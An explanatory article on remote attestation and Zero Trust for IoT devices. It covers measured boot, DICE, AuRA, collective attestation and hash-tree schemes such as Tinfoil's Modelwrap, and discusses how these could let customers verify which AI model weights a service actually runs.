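# Device attestation from IoT Zero Trust as a way to verify which AI model is running

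## What are remote attestation and Zero Trust?

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a machine sends signed evidence of its software and hardware state to a remote party, which checks it. Zero Trust is a security approach in which an organization checks identity and state before granting each access, regardless of network location. Some networks in the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of small connected devices such as sensors, meters and locks, combine the two by admitting a device only after its hardware has signed a report of the device's firmware. AI services raise a similar problem, but there the model to be checked runs on someone else's server.

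The operator of an AI service names a model on a web page or in a field of the response, but customers have only the operator's word that this model wrote the answer, because the model files stay on the operator's machines. Auditors and regulators are in nearly the same position. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public research funder that uses a language model to help score proposals. The funder has a good reason to hide the model and the scoring rubric, since applicants who knew them would tailor their proposals to them. An appeal board has an equally good reason to want proof that the funder used the declared model, rubric and prompt, since a careless configuration could put the wrong ones in place as easily as a dishonest official could. Bicakci proposes remote attestation as the remedy, claiming only that it can supply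 evidence of what ran on which input, not evidence that the score was fair.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the file, and in attestation it is called a measurement. A mismatch between two hashes shows that the files differ, but not whether they differ by a comma or entirely.

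A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed that exact message. The signature does not show that the message is true. In attestation, the private key sits inside a chip that never releases it, and the chip's manufacturer typically issues a certificate for the matching public key.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party sends and the machine must include in what it signs. Without one, a compromised machine could replay a report from before the compromise. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a matching nonce proves only that the machine signed the report after the checker chose the number, and that the measurements inside may be much older.

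### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing control to it, because a tampered program that hashed itself could record a false hash.

The hashes go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with between eight and twenty-four special registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into these registers. It can only "extend" them, by a rule that Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives in this form:

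new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, "old" is the register's present value, and the two bars mean joining the two strings end to end.

In a simplified example, the register holds a number from 0 to 999, starting at 0. A crude stand-in for the hash multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The approved bootloader measures 412, the kernel 305 and the application 118.

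1. Bootloader: 7 × 0 + 412 = 412, so the register holds 412.
2. Kernel: 7 × 412 + 305 = 3189, so the register holds 189.
3. Application: 7 × 189 + 118 = 1441, so the register holds 441.

Anyone who knows the three approved measurements can repeat the calculation and expect 441. If the kernel and the application swap places, the register ends at 319. If somebody alters the kernel so that its measurement is 306, the register ends at 448. The altered kernel's measurement is already in the register before the kernel runs, and the kernel can add to the record but not erase from it. With the toy arithmetic, the kernel could still hide the change by reporting a false application measurement of 111, which would take the register from 190 to 441. A real hash function prevents this because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit result.

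One number cannot show which programs went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists each measurement and what it belongs to. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how a checker uses the two together. The TPM puts its register values and the checker's nonce into a structure called a quote and signs it. The checker verifies the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register from the log, and compares the result with the signed value. The log itself is unsigned, but any edit to it breaks the match. If the values match, the checker then compares each log entry with its reference value, the measurement that an approved item should have. Checking individual entries is often necessary because operating systems load things in an order that varies from one start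 to the next, so there may be no single correct final number.

Plain measured boot doesn't stop bad software from starting. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, which covers Arm processors, the machine records what code was present but does not authenticate it. A router with malicious firmware can therefore boot normally and produce a valid quote. Comparing the quote with reference values reveals the malicious firmware.

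The first link in the chain, which no earlier stage has measured, is called a root of trust. It is the hardware or code that measures and signs, and everyone else assumes it works correctly. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if an attacker can subvert the first measurement, none of the later ones can be trusted. The maker of the TPM cannot guarantee the code that makes the first measurement, which lies outside the chip.

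The evidence also mostly covers startup. According to Intel's attestation documentation, an updated operating system kernel is not measured until the machine reboots. The time-of-check gap is the interval after a measurement in which the measured thing can change unnoticed. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of a running system's memory out of their scope because it is still an open research problem.

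### Attester, verifier and relying party

The terms for these exchanges come from RFC 9334, the RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023. It defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces a signed report, called evidence. The verifier evaluates the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result, for instance by letting the machine onto a network. The verifier relies on two other parties: an endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier's policy can accept one exact value, any value in a set, or any value within a range.

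One company may fill several of these roles at once. That is harmless in an office network, but less clearly harmless when the company running the machine is also the one being examined.

Messages travel between the roles in two main patterns. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and receives a result, much as an employer calls a candidate's former employers. In the passport pattern, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier, then presents it to any relying party that asks, as a traveler presents a passport at a border.

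Song, Fedrecheski and colleagues (2025), in *AuRA*, a design for attesting small IoT devices, prefer the background check when the attester has a poor connection, because the attester then needs to reach only the relying party. With the passport, the attester can reuse a result without a new appraisal each time, but the result ages, and the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. The background check is also less private, because the evidence passes through the relying party and may reveal details of the attester's internals.

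Birkholz and colleagues list machine learning among the uses of remote attestation. A manufacturer ships a model inside the devices it sells and releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device whose evidence passes. The model's owner is the relying party and the customer's device is the attester. A customer who wants to know what an AI service is running needs these roles reversed, with the operator's server as the attester and the customer, or someone the customer trusts, judging its evidence.

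### Zero Trust and the limits of a credential

Older network security focused on the perimeter, so a user, device or intruder that got past the firewall could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. A request therefore gets no extra trust for coming from the company's own network. The organization evaluates each request before granting access, gives the least privilege that the task needs, and does not automatically extend access from one resource to another.

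Two components control access in a Zero Trust system. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. Inside it, a policy engine evaluates the request against the rules and what is known about the requester, and a policy administrator carries out the decision by sending a command to open or close the connection. The policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the traffic, executes that command. Rose and colleagues compare the two components to an airport checkpoint. Everyone in the departure area beyond it, passenger or crew, counts as trusted. Zero Trust tries to make that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource.

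Attestation is one of the inputs to the access decision. A password or certificate can establish who is requesting access, but it isn't evidence of the condition of the machine that holds it. Song and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the firmware of an IoT device. The device still has its digital certificate and private key, so it joins the network as before and starts sending bogus data. Rose and colleagues state that a subject's credentials alone are not enough to authenticate a device. Similarly, an AI service's web certificate assures customers that they have reached the operator's server, but it doesn't show which weights that server has loaded.

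*Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 publications by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, argues that evidence of a device's health should come from hardware, because a compromised operating system can force the monitoring software to report a healthy state. The review also finds that few Zero Trust deployments have moved to hardware evidence, and that many still depend on weaker reports from the device's own software.

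### What a trusted execution environment measures

A TPM records the startup of a whole machine. This suits cloud servers poorly, because one company owns the machine while another runs its workload there, and the owner's administrators control everything beneath the other company's software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is isolated from the host's administrators and can attest what was loaded into it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that neither the host's operating system nor its hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones) can read it. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two hardware features that make this possible.

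Bicakci describes the resulting report as a measurement of the TEE's initial code and configuration, bound to the relying party's nonce and signed with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The recipient checks that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh.

The measurement covers only what the TEE held at launch. If the software inside opens a file later, as it often does with model weights, the evidence doesn't cover that file unless the software also measures it and adds the result.

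### What can change a model's answers

The weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up the model proper, and they are what most people mean by "which model". They never run alone. Everything else that shapes the answers is the serving configuration:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text |
| Chat template | The fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's turns and the model's turns |
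| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model reads and writes |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task or a customer |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight; quantization lowers the number to save memory and cost, which changes the file and can change the answers |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of each next token, and when the output stops |
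| Inference software | The program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, including its rounding |

Products built on a model add their own settings, which can matter as much as anything in the table. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant no longer had access to the reasons for its actions. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. In later, broader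 tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop from that instruction for two different models.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights did not change in any of this, so a hash of each model's weights would have matched its reference value throughout. Measuring the server's software might not have helped either, because the product sent the effort level to Anthropic's servers as a parameter and included the faulty instruction to discard reasoning in each request. Even with full access to its own code, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the reasoning bug.

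A model's name is too imprecise to attest, so a verifier needs an approved build, meaning the exact weights, serving configuration and software that a responsible party has signed off on. The verifier compares a server's evidence against measurements of the build's parts, called reference values.

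## How does a small device prove its firmware before joining a network?

A small device such as a sensor or a lock usually runs a single firmware image, often smaller than a megabyte, and its maker knows the hash of every version. The hard part is getting a fresh, signed copy of that hash to a verifier that can check it, over a slow radio link and on battery power. AuRA is a good example because Song and colleagues at the French research institute Inria built the whole exchange on a working device and timed each step.

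### AuRA, message by message

Before a device can use a network, it and the network usually have to authenticate each other and agree on an encryption key. EDHOC, an IETF protocol for small devices, does this in three short messages, each with room for optional data. AuRA puts the attestation in that optional data, without adding any messages.

In the test, the attester was a DotBot, an open-source micro-robot with a 64 MHz microcontroller and a Bluetooth radio. The relying party was the controller, a program on a nearby computer that decides whether the robot may join. A web server acted as the verifier. The exchange ran as follows:

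1. The robot opens the handshake with a 42-byte message. Most of it belongs to EDHOC, including a temporary public key, and 4 bytes list the types of evidence that the robot can produce.
2. The controller forwards the list to the verifier, along with an identifier for this handshake. The verifier picks an evidence type, generates a nonce and ties the nonce to the identifier, so that it can handle many devices at once without confusing their answers.
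3. The controller sends the chosen type and the nonce to the robot in the second message, which is 59 bytes long. Attestation accounts for 13 of them.
4. The robot authenticates the controller, hashes its entire 520 kB firmware image, puts the hash and the nonce into a token, and signs the token with its private key.
5. The robot sends the token, encrypted, in the third message. The token takes up 202 of the message's 223 bytes.
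6. The controller passes the token to the verifier, which already has the robot's public key. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then looks up the hash in its list of accepted firmware versions. If the result is good, the controller admits the robot.

The three messages differ in how well they protect their contents. Anyone in radio range can read the evidence types in the first message. EDHOC encrypts the second, but an attacker who takes part in the handshake may still learn its contents. The third, which carries the firmware hash, is protected against both eavesdroppers and active attackers. Without that protection, an attacker could use the hash to identify the robot's firmware version and the known bugs to try.

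The token follows the Entity Attestation Token format, which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025. The format gives attesters and verifiers a common way to write claims such as the nonce, the device's identity and its measurements. Song and colleagues compared two versions and chose the one built on short software identification tags, because it needs only 90 bytes at minimum and no particular hardware. Arm's version needs at least 195 bytes for its required fields and a processor with Arm's TrustZone isolation.

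The whole handshake took 5.51 seconds and used 88 millicoulombs of charge, 63% of it for attestation. Signing the token took 2.05 seconds and hashing the firmware took 1.53, while transmitting the third message took about 0.002, so computation was the bottleneck. All the cryptography ran in software, and Song and colleagues estimate that a chip with cryptographic hardware could do that part up to twice as fast. A coin cell rated at 220 milliampere-hours stores about 792 coulombs, enough in theory for 9,000 such handshakes. Attestation also added 1,927 bytes to the program and 1,480 bytes to its working memory, well under 1% of what the microcontroller has.

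The method may become an internet standard. *Remote attestation over EDHOC* (Song and Selander, 2026) describes it and is an IETF working-group draft that had reached version 06 by July 2026. Song and Selander's slides for a May 2026 meeting list worked examples beyond the robot's case. One uses the passport pattern. In another, the party that answers the handshake supplies the evidence instead of the party that opens it. An AI service would need this arrangement because its customers open the connection.

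AuRA carries evidence but does not specify which part of the device produces it. As in measured boot, tampered firmware must not be allowed to measure itself. Designers therefore usually keep the signing key and the measuring code in an isolated part of the processor, from which the ordinary firmware can only request a token.

### A key that depends on the firmware

A TPM would provide that isolation, but many small devices lack the space, power or computing capacity for one. *An Experimental Approach for Establishing TLS Trusted Channels with Device Identification*, by Berbecaru, Sisinni and colleagues, explains two less demanding designs from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that wrote the TPM standard.

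The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) requires very little hardware. Each device has a random secret of its own, a small piece of unchangeable logic that runs first, and a lock that blocks any further reading of the secret until the next restart. At startup, the logic hashes the first layer of updatable code and combines that hash with the device secret. Each layer then does the same for the next one:

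secret 1 = f(device secret, hash of layer 1)

secret 2 = f(secret 1, hash of layer 2)

Here f is a one-way function, meaning nobody can work backwards from its output to its inputs. The toy arithmetic from the TPM example (multiply by 7, add the measurement, keep the last three digits) shows the effect. Suppose the device secret is 583, the bootloader's measurement is 412 and the application's is 118.

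- With the approved code, secret 1 is 493 and secret 2 is 569.
- If somebody alters the bootloader so that it measures 413, secret 1 becomes 494 and secret 2 becomes 576.
- On another device with the secret 584 and the same approved code, the results are 500 and 618.

The final secret therefore depends on both the device and every layer of its code. An altered bootloader receives 494 and can't calculate 493 without the device secret, which the lock has already made inaccessible. In the toy version it could guess, but a real secret is far too long for that. The device doesn't need to store the derived secrets because it recalculates them at each start.

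A device can use public-key cryptography to turn such a secret into proof. The first layer derives an identity key pair, whose public half the manufacturer can certify. It then derives a second pair, the alias key, from its own secret and the hash of the firmware it is about to start, and certifies the alias key with the identity key. Because the identity key is hard to replace, the first layer never passes on its private half and erases it after use. The firmware signs its evidence with the alias key, and a verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the device and then to its firmware. Skartsilas (2025) built a DICE-based protocol of this kind on an STM32 microcontroller for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Asymmetric Attestation Protocol for Constrained IoT Devices*.

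Some devices are too limited even for public-key cryptography. For these, Berbecaru and colleagues use the final secret as a key that the sensor shares with the server. When the sensor connects, the encrypted handshake succeeds only if both sides hold the same key, and the sensor can derive that key only if it started the approved code. A successful connection therefore verifies the firmware without a separate report. However, the server also holds the key, so it could impersonate the sensor. A failed handshake also doesn't show which firmware the sensor was running, whereas a signed hash would.

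The other design, Measurement and Attestation RootS (MARS), is closer to a small TPM. It keeps measurements in protected registers, derives keys from a built-in seed and authenticates reports. These functions run in a block of logic that the main processor can call but not see inside. MARS leaves out most of the TPM's other cryptographic services.

| | TPM | DICE | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | A security chip | A device secret, fixed startup logic and a read lock | A small isolated block, often inside the main chip |
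| Where the firmware's hash goes | Into registers | Into the device's keys | Into registers, and into keys if the designer wishes |
| How the device proves its state | It signs the register values | It uses a key that other firmware could not have derived | It signs or authenticates the register values |

MARS is still experimental. Berbecaru and colleagues had no MARS hardware and ran the Trusted Computing Group's software emulator on a laptop, in a container with 8 MB of memory. Measurement and key derivation took about 3 milliseconds per layer, and the connection handshake took less than 6 milliseconds. These times come from a 2.7 GHz processor, so they are a poor guide to how long a microcontroller would take.

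Some processors can protect a signing key without dedicated security hardware. *LIRA-V* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan, 2021) hid the key inside program instructions on a RISC-V microcontroller and set the chip's memory protection so that the processor could run those instructions but no program could read them. Code in read-only memory did the hashing. Two such devices attested each other in 11 seconds when each hashed 64 KB, and in 31 seconds when each hashed 256 KB. Almost all of the increase comes from hashing, and for any attester the amount of hashing grows in proportion to the size of what it measures.

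### Onboarding and access decisions

Onboarding is the process that gives a new device its credentials for a particular network. *Trusted Internet of Things (IoT) Device Network-Layer Onboarding and Lifecycle Management* (Fagan, Marron and colleagues, 2025), a NIST practice guide, distinguishes two kinds of credential. The manufacturer installs a birth credential, a permanent identity such as a private key with a certificate. The network later supplies a network credential, which works only on that network. Before it does, the device and the network authenticate each other, check that the other has permission, and open an encrypted channel. Attestation would fit into the permission check, so that a device with the wrong firmware never receives a network credential.

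The project built five versions of this process with eleven industry partners, and none used attestation. The original call for partners included attestation services, but the finished guide leaves attestation to future work. Missing hardware only partly explains this. Some devices in the second and third builds had no secure storage, but the sensor in the first build and the small computer in the fifth both had a TPM, which the builders used to protect keys. In the fourth build, a person typed in a passphrase, which the guide does not count as trusted onboarding.

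The fifth build, from the British company NquiringMinds, comes closest to Zero Trust because it keeps checking devices after they have joined. It removes a device from the network unless all of these remain true:

- the network's owner trusts the manufacturer;
- an authorized user trusts the device;
- the device has a known type;
- the list of software for that type has a low enough vulnerability score;
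- the device has not contacted an address on a deny list.

None of these checks reads the device's firmware. The vulnerability score describes what a device of that type should contain, so a sensor with malicious firmware would still have a good score, and its manufacturer and type would be unchanged. Only the last check could catch the sensor, and only if the sensor contacted an address already on the list.

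Salman and Budiyanto (2026), in *Enhancing industrial cybersecurity via IoT device-trusted remote attestation framework*, used TPM attestation results to control a firewall in a brewery testbed. When a device's measurements did not match the approved ones, the system rewrote the firewall's rules and cut the device off from the critical parts of the network in under 300 milliseconds. Attestation averaged 250 milliseconds per device over 300 trials, and the system caught every case of tampering in controlled tests.

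It also rejected healthy devices in up to 2% of cases. Hash comparison is deterministic, so these errors presumably came from outdated reference values or failed exchanges. In a plant with 200 devices, an error rate near 2% would disconnect about four healthy ones per round of checks, which could stop production. This is one small evaluation by the system's own designers, but it shows that a system can base access decisions directly on attestation results.

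Devices that move between networks pose a further problem. In *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, Shelby (2026) considers a drone that attests its firmware on a private 5G network, then flies out of range and falls back on LoRaWAN. This long-range, low-power radio network doesn't support device attestation and can't accept the evidence from the 5G network. It is also slow, carrying 300 to 50,000 bits per second. At the lowest rate, AuRA's third message alone would take about six seconds to send. A strict Zero Trust policy would have to either cut the drone off in flight or accept it on weaker grounds.

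The research literature has the same gap as the NIST builds. Wegscheider and colleagues restricted their review to papers that could apply to Zero Trust networks, but few of the 110 discuss the connection explicitly. Most of the designs use static evidence, meaning hashes of programs and settings that do not change during operation, and compare it with an allowlist of known good values. Designs that record a program's behavior while it runs often compare the record with a fixed list too. They also found little work on linking attestation to the systems that manage an organization's logins and access rights. One person screened the papers, so another reviewer might have chosen a somewhat different set, but NIST's independent project has the same gap.

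For a device that runs one file, comparing the file's hash with an allowlist is a strong test because any change to the file makes the check fail. However, the result applies only to the moment when the file was hashed.

### The time-of-check gap

In AuRA, the robot proves what its firmware was at the moment it hashed the image. The controller then admits the robot to the network, perhaps for months. This leaves a time-of-check gap. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour later and changes the program, the controller won't detect the change until the next attestation. If the next check is predictable, malware may restore the original code beforehand and return afterwards.

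The simplest solution is to measure more often. Shepherd and colleagues mention ERASMUS, a scheme in which devices take measurements at regular intervals. More frequent checks shorten the gap but use more energy. In AuRA's test, each attestation used about 55 mC of charge. At that rate, hourly checks alone would drain the coin cell described above in roughly 600 days, and checks every minute in roughly ten.

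Measuring also interrupts the processor's other work, which is a problem for a motor controller that must react within milliseconds. Wegscheider and colleagues describe several solutions. RealSWATT runs attestation continuously in the background on a separate processor core. RESERVE, designed for devices that harvest energy from their surroundings, divides the software into modules and checks as many as the available energy allows, so any one round may miss a change.

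AutoCert, another design in the review, gives the device a private key that its TPM has sealed to particular register values, so the device can use the key only while the TPM's registers hold those values. If software changes after a successful check and the registers record the change, the device loses access to the key and can no longer pass as healthy.

The registers change only when something measures new code and records the result, so an attack that alters memory without triggering a measurement leaves the key available. DICE has a similar limit. Altered firmware gets a different key at the next restart, but until then an intruder who has taken over the running program can use the key that the approved firmware derived.

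Some attacks don't change the code. Suppose a controller's program checks a password and then opens a valve. An attacker sends an overlong input that corrupts the program's memory and makes the processor jump straight to the instructions that open the valve. The code is still the approved version, so its hash matches. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this kind of attack. While the program runs, a protected component records the destination of each jump, and the verifier compares the record with the paths that the program could legitimately take. The verifier rejects any path that reaches the valve without passing through the password check.

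This is difficult because every loop and decision multiplies the number of legitimate paths, and the record itself grows quickly. Some of the designs that Wegscheider and colleagues review compress the record. Others train a machine-learning model to recognize normal runs from the record, or from side effects such as instruction counts and memory-cache use. A learned model can handle programs that are too complex for an exact list of paths, but it gives a statistical estimate instead of a definite match, so it can pass a bad run or fail a good one.

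Control-flow attestation also misses attacks that follow a legitimate path with corrupted data, such as changing the amount of a drug a pump delivers. DIALED, a design for small devices, also records every input the program receives. The verifier can then repeat the run on its own machine and check whether the results match. This covers more than the other methods described here, but the verifier needs a copy of the program and must redo the device's work.

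### Attesting a whole fleet

A factory or a city may have thousands of devices, and checking them one at a time puts a heavy load on the verifier. Collective attestation spreads the work across the devices. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) compares 40 such protocols, beginning with SEDA in 2015.

In SEDA, devices attest on request, and each one compares a hash of its firmware with a stored expected value. The network combines the results before they reach the verifier, which receives a single answer for the whole group. A protected component in each device must make this comparison, since malicious firmware would otherwise report a match.

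SEDA returns a single yes or no for the whole group of devices. This keeps the message short, but the result is "no" whether one sensor in a thousand is bad or all of them are, and a Zero Trust system has to know which device to disconnect. Most later protocols therefore return a result for each device, which makes their messages longer.

The protocols also differ in who judges the measurements. In some, such as AuRA, a central verifier does. In others, neighboring devices do, or a jury of devices, or all the devices together by consensus. Having a group judge avoids a single point of failure and suits networks that often lose contact with the center. It also means the owner has to trust that not too many devices in the group are compromised, instead of relying on one well-protected machine.

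A device that does not answer may be compromised, out of range or out of power. Some protocols count it as compromised, and others report it separately. A missing response can be a sign of physical tampering, because an attacker usually has to take a device offline to open it and alter its chips. LICAPA, one of the protocols that Wegscheider and colleagues cover, therefore has devices regularly collect timestamps endorsed by their recently attested neighbors. A device that was absent long enough to be tampered with cannot produce fresh timestamps.

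Almost all of the 40 protocols measure the stored program. Ahmadi and colleagues found only one, SADAN, that also attests control flow. Protocols for fleets mostly run the same check on more devices, so the time-of-check gap remains.

Data centers have a related bottleneck, because a TPM signs slowly and one server may host many virtual machines. CloudTA, also covered in the review by Wegscheider and colleagues, batches requests for many virtual machines and answers them with a single TPM quote.

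### When the firmware changes

An update changes the firmware's hash, and the verifier cannot distinguish an approved change from a malicious one unless it has the new reference value. If the devices update before the verifier receives that value, it rejects them all. AuRA's verifier avoids this by accepting several firmware versions, each with its own hash, so old and new versions can coexist while the update spreads.

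The old entry must be removed from the list once the update is complete. Until then, an attacker can reinstall the old version, exploit the bug that the update fixed, and still pass attestation.

With DICE, a firmware update also changes the device's keys. In the public-key form, the first layer derives a new alias key for the new firmware and certifies it with the same identity key, so the verifier still recognizes the device and needs only the new reference value. If the update replaces the first layer itself, the device's identity also changes, so manufacturers seldom change that layer.

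The shared-key form requires more care, because the server has to obtain the new key. Berbecaru and colleagues consider three things that the server might store:

- **The final key.** A leak does the least damage, but after an update somebody has to extract a new key from the device and install it on the server.
- **The secret of the boot layer.** The server can calculate the new key from the new firmware's hash. If the secret leaks, the owner has to give the device a new identity.
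- **The device secret.** The server can calculate every future key, but a leak compromises the device for good. Berbecaru and colleagues advise against anyone keeping a copy, including the manufacturer.

The update itself is the natural source of the new reference values. A firmware update usually comes with a manifest, a small signed file that lists the target devices, the update's version and the hash of the new image. The IETF's SUIT working group develops a standard format for these manifests. The device uses the hash to confirm that it received the right file. A verifier can use the same hash as its reference value, provided the device later measures exactly the same bytes in the same way.

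Keeping an up-to-date list for every product of every manufacturer is a lot of work. Wegscheider and colleagues describe a proposal by Ott and colleagues in which each device sends its evidence together with reference values signed by its vendor. The verifier then checks the vendor's signature instead of searching its own database. This works well when firmware comes from many vendors, but it lets whoever holds the vendors' signing keys decide which firmware is acceptable. The signature on an old version also remains valid after a bug is discovered, so the verifier still has to know the oldest version it should accept.

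## How can a short signed report cover hundreds of gigabytes of weights?

AuRA's robot hashed its firmware at about 340 kB per second. At that rate, hashing 140 GB of weights (70 billion parameters at two bytes each) would take nearly five days. Servers hash hundreds or thousands of times faster, so they take minutes.

A harder problem is that a TEE's launch measurement doesn't include the weights, because the inference software reads them from disk only after the virtual machine has started. An operator could leave the measured software unchanged, put a cheaper model on the disk and still produce valid evidence.

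### A hash tree that the kernel enforces

Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from TEEs, built a tool called Modelwrap to close this gap. The launch measurement covers the weights' fingerprint and the code that will check every later read against that fingerprint (Tinfoil, 2026).

The fingerprint is the root of a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a file has four blocks, which hash to 412, 305, 118 and 226. The toy rule from the earlier examples (multiply the first number by 7, add the second, keep the last three digits) can combine these hashes in pairs:

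- Blocks 1 and 2 give 7 × 412 + 305 = 3189, so 189.
- Blocks 3 and 4 give 7 × 118 + 226 = 1052, so 52.
- Those two results give 7 × 189 + 52 = 1375, so the root is 375.

Anyone who knows the root can check block 3 without reading the other blocks. They hash block 3, combine the result with 226, then combine 189 with that, and should get 375, the root. If an attacker has altered block 3 so that it hashes to 119, they get 382 instead. The helper numbers 226 and 189 can be stored on an untrusted disk because, with a real hash function, nobody knows how to find false ones that produce the right root.

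Modelwrap divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the tool's documentation, it uses 32-byte SHA-256 hashes and stores them in blocks of the same size. Each hash block therefore holds 128 hashes, and the tree combines them 128 at a time instead of two. For 140 GB, this gives:

| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 |
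| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The hash of the single block at level 4 is the 32-byte root. Combining hashes in pairs would require 26 levels. The four levels of hashes take up 1.1 GB, or about 0.8% of the weights' size, which matches the overhead Tinfoil measured.

The checking code is dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. When the inference software reads part of a weight file, dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the expected value. If they don't match, the software gets a read error instead of the data. The inference software needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, as published.

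The root reaches the signed report through a chain of hashes, which Tinfoil describes in its documentation:

1. A configuration file lists the root hash of the weights, the programs to run and the version of the virtual machine.
2. The hash of this file goes on the kernel command line, a short string of settings that the kernel receives at startup.
3. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the command line at launch, and signs the result.
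4. During startup, the measured software compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line. It then attaches the disk that holds the weights as read-only, with dm-verity checking it against the root hash in the file.

Changing one bit of the weights changes the root, which in turn changes the configuration file, the command line and the launch measurement. The evidence therefore identifies the only weights the server can read from that disk, even before the server has read any of them.

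Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a sample configuration for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model whose packed files take up 62.6 GB. The configuration specifies the exact revision to download and the root hash. The command that starts the server uses a file path containing the hash, but whoever writes the configuration chooses the model name that customers see. A verifier has to check the hash because the same name could be attached to any weights.

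For a public model, anyone can download the same revision, pack it with Tinfoil's open-source tool and compare the root hashes. The root hash covers the packed disk image, so packing the same files under a different version of the layout rules gives a different hash. Tinfoil therefore records the version in the configuration. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish their root hash, which lets customers confirm that the model has not changed, but not which model it is.

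Packing is done once per version of a model. In Tinfoil's own tests, it took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183 GB model, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2, which is 554 GB. Loading weights from a fast solid-state drive, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without. This delay usually occurs only when a server starts, and Tinfoil expects a newer Linux kernel to speed up these reads by roughly 35%.

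However, dm-verity checks only the disk it is attached to. If the measured software could also download weights from the network, or accept new ones through an administrator's command, the evidence would remain valid even when a different model was running. A reviewer therefore has to read the software and its configuration to confirm that weights can come only from the checked disk.

### Hashing the weights at startup

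A simpler design lets the measured server software hash the weights itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses this method in a system for parties who don't trust one another. For example, two banks might want to find the suspicious patterns that appear in both their lists of flagged accounts. A language model in a TEE reads both lists and returns only the shared patterns. Each bank needs proof that the agreed model did this, because a different model might leak its data.

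The hardware measures the server software, and the software hashes the weights once at startup, including any adapter. A signature then covers this digest and the verifier's nonce:

evidence = Sign(hash of weights, nonce)

The verifier trusts the digest because the launch measurement shows which program computed it. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds. If each weight took two bytes, the 8-billion-parameter model was hashed at about 270 MB per second, and Kimi K2 would need more than half an hour at that speed. An ordinary SHA-256 hash must process a file from beginning to end, but a hash tree lets many processor cores work on different blocks at once.

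The server reuses the model's digest for every answer. For each answer, it signs an inference receipt, a record that covers the system prompt, the inputs, the digest and the output, and so ties the answer to a named model and an attested machine. Having the processor sign each receipt would be slow, so the server creates a signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware attest that key once, and signs the receipts with it. In a question-answering test, signing with the hardware added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and signing with the key inside the TEE added 0.003% to 0.005%.

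Modelwrap's server can't load the wrong weights, while a server of the second kind would load them and sign their true digest, much as measured boot records a bad program without stopping it. The verifier therefore has to compare the digest with a reference value every time. But this design lets the operator change models without changing the measured software.

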